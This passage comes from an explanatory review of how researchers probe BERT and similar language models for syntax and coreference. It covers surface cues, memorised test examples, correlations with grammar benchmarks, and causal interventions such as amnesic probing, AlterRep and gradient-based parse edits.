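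Distance and depth both lowered accuracy considerably, while surprisal had little effect. A distance of only three words between subject and verb reduced accuracy by about 40 percentage points, although the polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's. For links at depth 10 in the web text, the probes did about as well as the raw embeddings.

They also tested sentences with a distracting noun between the subject and the verb, such as "The keys to the cabinet are big". Such sentences can expose a probe that links each verb to the noun just before it. With just one distracting noun, the probes produced more incorrect trees than correct ones. They often linked the verb to both nouns instead of linking the preposition to its noun. BERT-large, which uses context from both sides, made this error somewhat less often.

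The error was more common when the distracting noun had the same number as the subject. In "The mouse by the cat moves", the verb agrees with both nouns, while in "The mouse by the cats moves" it agrees only with "mouse". Errors also increased when the verb had the wrong form. The probes' success therefore depends partly on agreement, which usually accompanies being the subject but is not the same as being the subject.

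Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest several causes. Most links in the training data join adjacent words, which biases the probe towards short links. The models may encode syntax in a form that a linear probe distorts, or may not encode it fully. The results cannot separate these causes, so they are stronger evidence about what the probes detect than about what the embeddings contain. Even so, the probes found links far more accurately than the raw embeddings or a baseline based on word positions.

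The small effect of surprisal fits the modest drops that Arps and colleagues found with rearranged real words. It also suggests that the larger drop on invented words is not due only to those words being unexpected. An invented word may lack the familiar starting vector that a real word has even in an odd sentence.

### Surface cues to coreference

A coreference probe can use several cues that have no equivalent in grammatical role. In the chef sentence, for example, a probe that compared only animacy would get all six pairs right.

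The table lists four such cues, with an example where each is misleading or useless:

| Cue | Why it often works | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated words | Two uses of a name usually refer to the same person | "The chef from Lyon thanked the chef from Paris" |
| Number and gender | "She" cannot refer to "the onion" | "Anna paid Maria because she had cooked" |
| Distance | Pronouns often refer to something nearby | "The chef who trained the waiter praised himself" |
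| Easy negatives | Most unlinked pairs are obviously different things | Pairs that match in number, gender and animacy |

Simple rules based on the first and third cues already find many antecedents, as in the comparison by Clark and colleagues. Every unlinked pair counts as a negative example, so some negatives are easy. A probe needs hardly any knowledge of reference to reject the pair "the chef" and "the onion".

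Pairs of sentences can control for all four cues at once, much as swapped nouns do for grammatical role. For example, "she" probably refers to Maria in "Anna paid Maria because she had cooked" and to Anna in "Anna paid Maria because she had eaten". The mentions, their agreement and their distances are the same in both sentences, so a probe that relied only on these cues would give the same answers for both and be right half the time. The Winograd-style pairs are built this way, and most models scored close to chance on them.

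### Test examples that repeat the training data

Many test examples in edge probing can be solved by memorizing the training data, without using any embedding. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* counts the test words, phrases and pairs that appear in the training data with only one label, where that label is also the right answer in the test. These make up 37 percent of the OntoNotes coreference pairs, 38 percent of the dependency labels in the English Web Treebank and 62 percent of those in the Penn Treebank.

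The study then removed these examples from the test sets and compared BERT-base with a copy that had random weights. The table shows accuracy before and after the removal for a probe with one hidden layer. (The scores before removal follow from the percentage drops that the study reports.)

| Task | Trained BERT | Random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels, English Web Treebank | 86.4 → 80.6 | 58.1 → 42.4 |
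| Dependency labels, Penn Treebank | 93.1 → 86.9 | 65.2 → 44.1 |
| Semantic roles, OntoNotes | 84.6 → 80.3 | 59.8 → 51.1 |
| Dependency links, English Web Treebank | 83.7 → 79.3 | 76.2 → 72.7 |

For dependency labels, the scores with random weights fell much further, so the probes on random weights had depended more on memorised examples. The gap between trained and random BERT on the Penn Treebank labels grew from 28 to 43 points, so BERT's training contributes more to these scores than the original test sets suggest.

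The study argues that description length may be unnecessary for such large datasets, because simple probes separate trained from random models once repeated examples are removed. Dependency links are a counterexample. The gap between trained and random models stayed at about 7 points, and with a linear probe on the Penn Treebank, random RoBERTa scored slightly higher than trained RoBERTa (64.2 against 63.9 percent). One likely reason is that the probes received the average of the two words' embeddings. A linear probe can't compare two words from their average, for the same reason it can't when the embeddings are placed end to end.

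For coreference, removing the repeated examples raised the linear probes' scores instead of lowering them. The study attributes this to an imbalance in the test set, where 78 percent of the pairs do not corefer. It therefore also tested the probes on a balanced set, where guessing would score 50 percent:

| Probe | Trained BERT | Random BERT | Trained RoBERTa | Random RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
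| Linear | 70.5 | 60.4 | 72.9 | 58.4 |
| One hidden layer | 85.9 | 73.1 | 87.4 | 73.1 |

The probe with a hidden layer scored 23 points above chance on BERT with random weights, which contain no knowledge of English. This score most likely comes from repeated words and memorised word pairs. Training BERT added another 13 points, some of which may come from agreement and animacy, since balancing the labels does not remove those cues.

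The study also includes difficult pronouns similar to the Winograd-style pairs. Without repeated examples, the probe with a hidden layer scored 59.9 percent on trained BERT and 51.6 percent on trained RoBERTa, compared with about 50 percent on the random versions. The linear probe was at chance on all four models.

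## Does the model use the information a probe finds?

Even when a probe detects grammatical role itself rather than a correlated cue, it measures only what an embedding contains. The rest of the model may not use that information, so showing that it does requires other evidence, preferably from an intervention.

### Information that the task did not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy showed in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) that networks can encode properties their task never required. They used natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. To make subject number useless for the task, they kept only pairs in which both sentences had a singular subject. They trained some networks on these pairs and others on equally large samples of unrestricted pairs, then probed the sentence vectors for subject number. They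 repeated this for tense and object number.

The table shows probe accuracy for a recurrent network, where guessing would score 50 percent. The network started either with GloVe word vectors or with random ones:

| Property | GloVe, unrestricted pairs | GloVe, property constant | Random, unrestricted pairs | Random, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
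| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

The probe's scores were almost the same whether or not the property could help with the task. Much of the information came from the GloVe vectors, which contained it before the network learned the task. The probe can't have got these scores by memorising labels, because the words that carried the property in the test sentences were not in its training data.

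The restriction was imperfect because the rules that sorted the sentences agreed with the probing benchmark's labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time, so some plural subjects probably remained among the singular ones. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings began with the same letter, *a* or *b*, and inserted the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. The *c* was irrelevant to the task, but a probe could still detect it well above chance. It was harder to detect when the network had smaller vectors, although the network's accuracy on the task stayed the same. A network apparently keeps irrelevant information when its vectors are larger than the task requires.

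These were older networks, not Transformers, and each had one narrow task. The argument is harder to apply to a language model, because almost any grammatical property helps predict some word in some sentence.

### Do better probe scores go with better grammar?

If models used the syntax that probes find, one might expect models with higher probe scores to make fewer grammatical mistakes. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 openly available models of up to 8 billion parameters. It measured grammar with BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail, such as "The guests who conceal every waiter donate" and the same sentence with "donates". A model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 13 grammatical phenomena.

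The study used the structural probe, a variant of it that can only rotate and rescale the embeddings, and a probe that picks the head of each word. It then fitted a straight line to the 32 models:

BLiMP accuracy = β₀ + β₁ × probe score + error.

| Probe | Slope β₁ | p-value | Adjusted R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.133 | 0.117 | 0.049 |
| Rotation and rescaling | 0.127 | 0.157 | 0.035 |
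| Head of each word | 0.000 | 0.998 | −0.033 |

None of the slopes is statistically significant. The line for the best probe explains about 5 percent of the variation in accuracy (adjusted R², which corrects for chance).

The structural probe and its variant had a significant fit with only one of the 13 phenomena, anaphor agreement, in which a word such as "themselves" must match its antecedent. The structural probe explained 27 percent of the variation in that phenomenon, and its variant explained 36 percent. According to the study, this result is likely spurious because a control probe, which predicts how similar two words' GloVe vectors are and needs no syntax, also had a significant fit with one phenomenon, irregular word forms.

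The control weakens the anaphor result less than this suggests, because it fitted a different phenomenon and adding it to the regression left both anaphor slopes almost unchanged and still significant (p = 0.040 and 0.005). It shows that a probe can match a grammar score for reasons unrelated to syntax, but not that this happened with anaphors. The study also suggests that accuracy on these pairs may be too close to its maximum to be informative.

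For some of the hardest pairs, the study also checked, within individual models, whether the structural probe found the link that decides the answer, such as the one between "guests" and "donate". In three of four such sets, the probe and the model both succeeded or both failed on only 40 to 60 percent of sentences for most models. They would agree on 50 percent if they were unrelated and at least one of them succeeded half the time.

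The study argues that this lack of predictive power comes before any question of cause and effect. But a comparison across models can't show whether any one model uses the information a probe finds. If every model relied on the subject's number to choose a verb form, and their remaining errors all came from rare verbs, probe scores and accuracy would be unrelated across models. Yet erasing the subject's number would severely reduce every model's accuracy. A better-trained model could also score higher on both measures without using the information the probe extracts. The probe scores also average over every link in a sentence, while agreement depends on one. The results are good evidence against ranking models' grammar by their probe scores, but only weak evidence about what happens inside any one model.

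### Removing what a probe reads

An intervention tests use more directly. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from BERT's embeddings and measured how well BERT still predicted words. The erasing method, iterative nullspace projection, repeats two steps:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the property from the embeddings.
2. Subtract from every embedding the part that lies along the direction the probe uses.

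They stopped when a new probe could barely do better than always choosing the most common label, then passed the edited embeddings through the rest of the model.

For a probe with weights θ, the second step multiplies each embedding by

*P* = *I* − θθᵀ/‖θ‖²,

where *I* leaves a vector unchanged and the other term picks out its part along θ. In the worked example about training a probe, the weights were (2, −2), and "chef" had the embedding (0.9, 0.2) as a subject and (0.1, 0.8) as an object:

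| "Chef" as | Before | Score | After | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | (0.9, 0.2) | 1.4 | (0.55, 0.55) | 0 |
| Object | (0.1, 0.8) | −1.4 | (0.45, 0.45) | 0 |

The old probe now gives both the subject and the object a probability of 0.5. But a new probe could still separate them, because the two numbers add up to 1.1 for the subject and 0.9 for the object, so the method has to repeat. A second round would remove that difference too, and since each vector has only two numbers, both vectors would become zero.

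The same can happen in a real model, so Elazar and colleagues also removed equally many random directions. If random removal does as much damage, the experiment is no evidence that the property matters. The table shows their results for BERT-base when it had to fill in a hidden word, using embeddings from the last layer. All figures except the number of directions are percentages:

| Property removed | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction before | After removal | After random removal |
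|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 820 | 71.2 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 675 | 78.3 | 57.0 | 6.0 | 24.7 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 240 | 84.4 | 57.0 | 33.3 | 54.6 |
| Type of name | 95 | 90.7 | 57.7 | 48.4 | 56.9 |
| Start of a phrase | 35 | 85.5 | 57.7 | 56.9 | 57.5 |
| End of a phrase | 52 | 83.2 | 57.7 | 56.2 | 57.3 |

The clearest result is for the 12 parts of speech. Removing them lowered BERT's prediction accuracy by almost 24 points, compared with about 2 for random directions. Most of the loss was on grammatical words. Accuracy on determiners such as "the" fell from 82 to 17 percent, while accuracy on nouns fell only from 43 to 34 percent. A probe could read phrase boundaries with about 85 percent accuracy, yet removing them barely affected BERT's predictions. BERT may have finished using them in earlier layers.

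The experiment is uninformative for dependency labels, which include subject and object, because BERT-base's embeddings have only 768 dimensions and removing 820 directions erased everything. Elazar and colleagues also tested BERT on words it could see and only had to reproduce. In that test, removing 738 directions for dependency labels cut accuracy from 94.1 to 7.1 percent, while removing random directions cut it to 12.3 percent. The 5-point difference is weak evidence for their conclusion that dependency information is important for word prediction, because both removals left very little of the embedding.

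In another control, they restored the erased information by attaching a short vector for the correct label to each edited embedding, then retrained the output layer. With visible words, accuracy after the removal of dependency labels rose from 7.1 to 73.8 percent. With hidden words, it rose only from 4.7 to 20.5 percent, so the removal had destroyed much more than the labels. Even a full recovery would be ambiguous, because the correct label is itself a hint about a hidden word. When they restored the 12 part-of-speech labels, accuracy ended up higher than before the removal, at 66.5 percent.

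When the words were visible, a property's probe accuracy had almost no correlation with the effect of removing it (p = 0.871). This result has become a standard argument against inferring that a model uses a property because a probe can find it, but it rests on six properties, and the removals differed greatly in size. The phrase-boundary results are more convincing evidence for the same point.

### Where BERT uses the number of a noun

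A more specific test looks at behaviour that requires the erased property. Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues (2022), in *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number*, used subject–verb agreement. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", BERT has to prefer "goes" to "go", so it needs the number of "boy". The sentences came from Wikipedia. Lasri and colleagues erased number either from the subject noun or from the hidden verb, one layer at a time. The table shows how many percentage points of agreement accuracy BERT-base lost:

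| Layer edited | Number removed from the noun | Number removed from the hidden verb |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32 | 1 |
| 4 | 28 | 1 |
| 6 | 22 | 1 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 29 |
| 11 | 0 | 33 |
| 12 | 0 | 23 |

Removing as many random directions cost at most 6 points, and usually nothing.

A linear probe can recover the noun's number almost perfectly at every layer. But from layer 9 on, erasing this information at the noun doesn't affect which verb form BERT predicts, because by then BERT has passed it on to the verb's position. A probe on the noun at layer 10 would therefore be accurate but would not show how BERT predicts the verb form at that stage.

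A probe can also be accurate while using directions that the model hardly relies on. Lasri and colleagues trained one probe on nouns and verbs together, and it read number perfectly from both, even when the verb was hidden. Erasing the probe's directions from the noun hurt BERT's subject-verb agreement, but erasing them from the hidden verb had little effect. Erasing directions learned only from verbs had no effect at the noun, and vice versa. BERT evidently stores number differently in nouns and verbs, and the shared probe had found a pattern in the hidden verbs that BERT hardly used.

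They also traced how information gets from the noun to the verb by blocking attention to the noun. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when the verb could not attend to the noun directly, and by up to 40 when no word could. Most of the information therefore reaches the verb through other words.

These results concern number, which is simpler than grammatical role. Lasri and colleagues already knew which noun was the subject and edited its embedding, so their experiment shows that BERT uses the subject's number, but not how BERT identifies the subject.

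### Moving a verb into the wrong clause

*Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) comes closer to answering that question. In "The skater that the officers love ___ happy", the hidden verb lies outside the relative clause "that the officers love", so its subject is "skater". If BERT treated the verb as part of the clause, it should predict "are", to agree with "officers".

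Their method, AlterRep, changes a property instead of erasing it. It starts with the same series of linear probes, here trained to tell words inside a relative clause from words outside. It then splits the embedding *h* of the hidden verb into a part *h*_N that the probes can't use and a part *h*_w along each probe's direction *w*. The edited embedding is

*h*′ = *h*_N + α Σ *s*_w *h*_w.

Each *s*_w is 1 or −1, whichever makes that probe give the desired answer, and α sets the strength of the change. In the two-number example, the subject "chef" at (0.9, 0.2) is the sum of (0.55, 0.55) and (0.35, −0.35). With α = 1, reversing the sign of the second part gives (0.2, 0.9), and the probe's score changes from 1.4 to −1.4.

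The probes learned from generated sentences in the past tense, where most verbs have the same form in singular and plural. This made it unlikely that the edit would change number directly. Ravfogel and colleagues edited the hidden verb's embedding along eight directions, set α to 4, and measured the probability of error:

P(error) = P(wrong form) / (P(wrong form) + P(right form)).

In BERT-base, the error probability was 8 percent before any edit. Marking the verb as inside the clause raised it by up to 14 percentage points, with the largest effect in layer 7. Marking the verb as outside lowered it by at most 2 points, but there was little room for improvement. Among sentences that BERT had originally got wrong, marking it as outside lowered the error probability by up to 16 points.

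Probes could predict clause membership accurately from every layer, but the edits had the expected effects only in layers 5 to 8. In BERT-large, the effects were in layers 12 to 17 of 24.

The strongest part of the study is its set of cases where the edit should have no effect. When both nouns are plural, the verb is plural whichever clause it belongs to, and the edit had no significant effect. It also had no significant effect in sentences without a relative clause. Edits along random directions caused small changes that did not fit the predictions. General damage to the embedding would be unlikely to produce such a selective pattern. Edits learned from one type of relative clause also worked on others, though less strongly, so BERT uses some information that is common to all of them.

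Ravfogel and colleagues suggest using the method to make a patient look like an agent and testing whether a model then draws different conclusions from the sentence. This would directly test whether the model uses information about who did what to whom.

### Changing the parse that a probe reads

The structural probe reads a whole tree, so researchers can't reverse a few directions to get a different one. Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021), in *What if This Modified That?*, adjusted the embeddings by gradient descent instead. They kept the trained probe fixed, gave it a different parse as the correct answer, and repeatedly changed the embeddings in the direction that lowered its loss:

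*z*′ ← *z*′ − η ∇*L*(probe(*z*′), desired parse),

where *z*′ starts as the model's own embedding and η is the size of each step. Training a probe changes its weights to fit the embeddings. Here the embeddings change to fit the probe.

They chose sentences with two valid parses, such as "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling". The missing word is "were" if the woman saw both the boy and the dog, and "was" if she saw only the boy. They ran BERT-large on 243 sentences of this kind and 60 such as "When the dog scratched the vet ___ ran".

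When the edits were made using a probe that reads the distances between words in the tree, edits toward the plural parse made plural verbs more likely and edits toward the singular parse made them less likely, across many of the middle layers. Edits made using a probe that reads each word's depth below the root had no consistent effect. Both probes had scored well on ordinary text, so their accuracy did not predict this difference.

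Tucker and colleagues then repeated the experiment on a version of BERT trained to answer questions. The edits again produced the intended trees, but the answers did not change consistently. They took this as a sign that the question-answering model might not use syntax.

A year later, a group that included the same researchers reached a different conclusion. Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, suspected that BERT stores syntax more than once. If the probe reads one copy and the model another, an edit changes only the probe's copy. They estimated how much information about tree depth BERT-base's embeddings held:

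| Part of the embedding | Information (nats) |
|---|---|
| First 384 numbers | 2.2 |
| Last 384 numbers | 2.6 |
| All 768 numbers | 2.7 |

If the halves held different information, the total would be 4.8. Most of what one half contains is therefore also in the other.

To make a probe use every copy of the information, they switched off a random share of its inputs during training. Edits based on these dropout probes had much larger effects. With 40 percent of inputs off, even edits based on the depth probe changed BERT's predictions, and the question-answering model changed its answers to prompts such as "I saw the men and the women were tall. Who was tall?" The dropout probes parsed less accurately than the ordinary ones but were a better guide to what the model uses.

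Moving the embeddings toward the correct parse also raised the model's score on questions whose answers depend on verb agreement. For example, the model was given "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green" and asked what was green. The answer is the cabinet, because "was" is singular and "keys" is plural.

Two models trained for natural language inference showed no effect with any probe. This is only weak evidence that they ignore syntax. On the ambiguous sentences, both models gave the same answer to every prompt before and after the edits, so a change in the parse had little chance of showing up.

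### What can go wrong with an edit

A useful edit has to change all of the property and nothing else. Elazar and colleagues call these requirements completeness and selectivity (a different sense from the selectivity of a probe), and both are hard to meet.

An edit can damage information other than the property it targets. Subjects are more often animate than objects, so a direction that separates the two roles will also carry some information about animacy. If erasing that direction made BERT worse at choosing between "who" and "which", the loss would look like evidence that BERT uses grammatical role. Erasing random directions doesn't control for this, because they don't single out related properties. Ravfogel and colleagues' sentences where the edit should change nothing are a better safeguard, and so is Lasri and colleagues' test of noun directions on verbs.

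An edit can also leave the property in a form that no linear probe detects. In the earlier example of active and passive clauses, no linear probe can identify the agent, so the removal method would stop without removing anything, and a later layer could still work out the agent. BERT shows signs of this. When Elazar and colleagues erased the parts of speech of visible words from one of the first seven layers, probes on the following layers lost only 6 to 13 points. The later layers may have rebuilt the information from remaining traces or taken it from other words.

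Finally, an edit can push an embedding outside the model's normal range. The relative-clause study used α = 4, which would move the subject "chef" in the two-number example from (0.9, 0.2) to (−0.85, 1.95), far from any real "chef". Later layers were not trained on such vectors, so their response may not reflect normal processing. Ravfogel and colleagues found similar trends with other values of α. Tucker and colleagues suspected this problem in 2022, when their most extreme edits to the question-answering model began to lower its score again.

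Positive results therefore deserve more weight than negative ones. If an edit shifts the output in the way grammar predicts, and only in the sentences where it should, accidental damage is an unlikely explanation. If the output doesn't change, the model may not use the property, or the edit may have missed the form that the model uses. The reversal on question answering is an example of an edit missing that form. In their March 2026 review, *Processing and Representation of Linguistic Properties in Large Language Models*, Rocchetti and Ferrara write that changes in predictions after nullspace projection can verify that the model was using the information, but this holds only with controls for general damage and for related properties.

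Most of this evidence comes from BERT, but some work tests left-to-right models. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* describes a 2022 study in which Eisape and colleagues intervened on GPT-2's internal states as it generated text. The intervention methods also need testing. CausalGym, a benchmark that Arora, Jurafsky and Potts introduced in 2024, evaluates them by their effect on next-word predictions in minimal pairs.

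### Interventions on reference

None of these edits changes what a pronoun refers to. The closest evidence comes from the study of plural reference described earlier, in which edits changed the pronoun a model predicted. This shows that the model uses information about referents when it produces a pronoun, but a coreference probe usually tests the link between two mentions already in the text.

Another related problem is binding, or keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. After "Anna is the chef and Maria is the waiter", a model has to connect Anna with cooking and Maria with serving. The study of objects in boxes, described earlier, also concerns binding, because the model had to connect each object with its box. Binding differs from coreference, which relates two expressions for the same entity. A model could answer "Who is the chef?" from the binding alone, without linking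 any pronoun to its antecedent. But if the text continues "The chef sat down", coreference depends on binding, because the model needs to know Anna's job to recognise that "the chef" is Anna. An experiment that exchanged the two women's jobs inside the model would therefore test binding directly and coreference only in such continuations.

A direct test of coreference could use a sentence such as "Anna paid Maria because she had cooked", followed by "The person who had cooked was". Researchers would train probes to tell pronouns that refer to the first name from pronouns that refer to the second. They would then reverse the embedding of "she" along the directions the probes use, and check whether the model's answer changes from Maria to Anna. As a control, the same edit should not change the model's answer to a question about who paid. In a left-to-right model, researchers would probably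 have to edit a later word instead, because the embedding of "she" can't reflect "had cooked", which comes after it.
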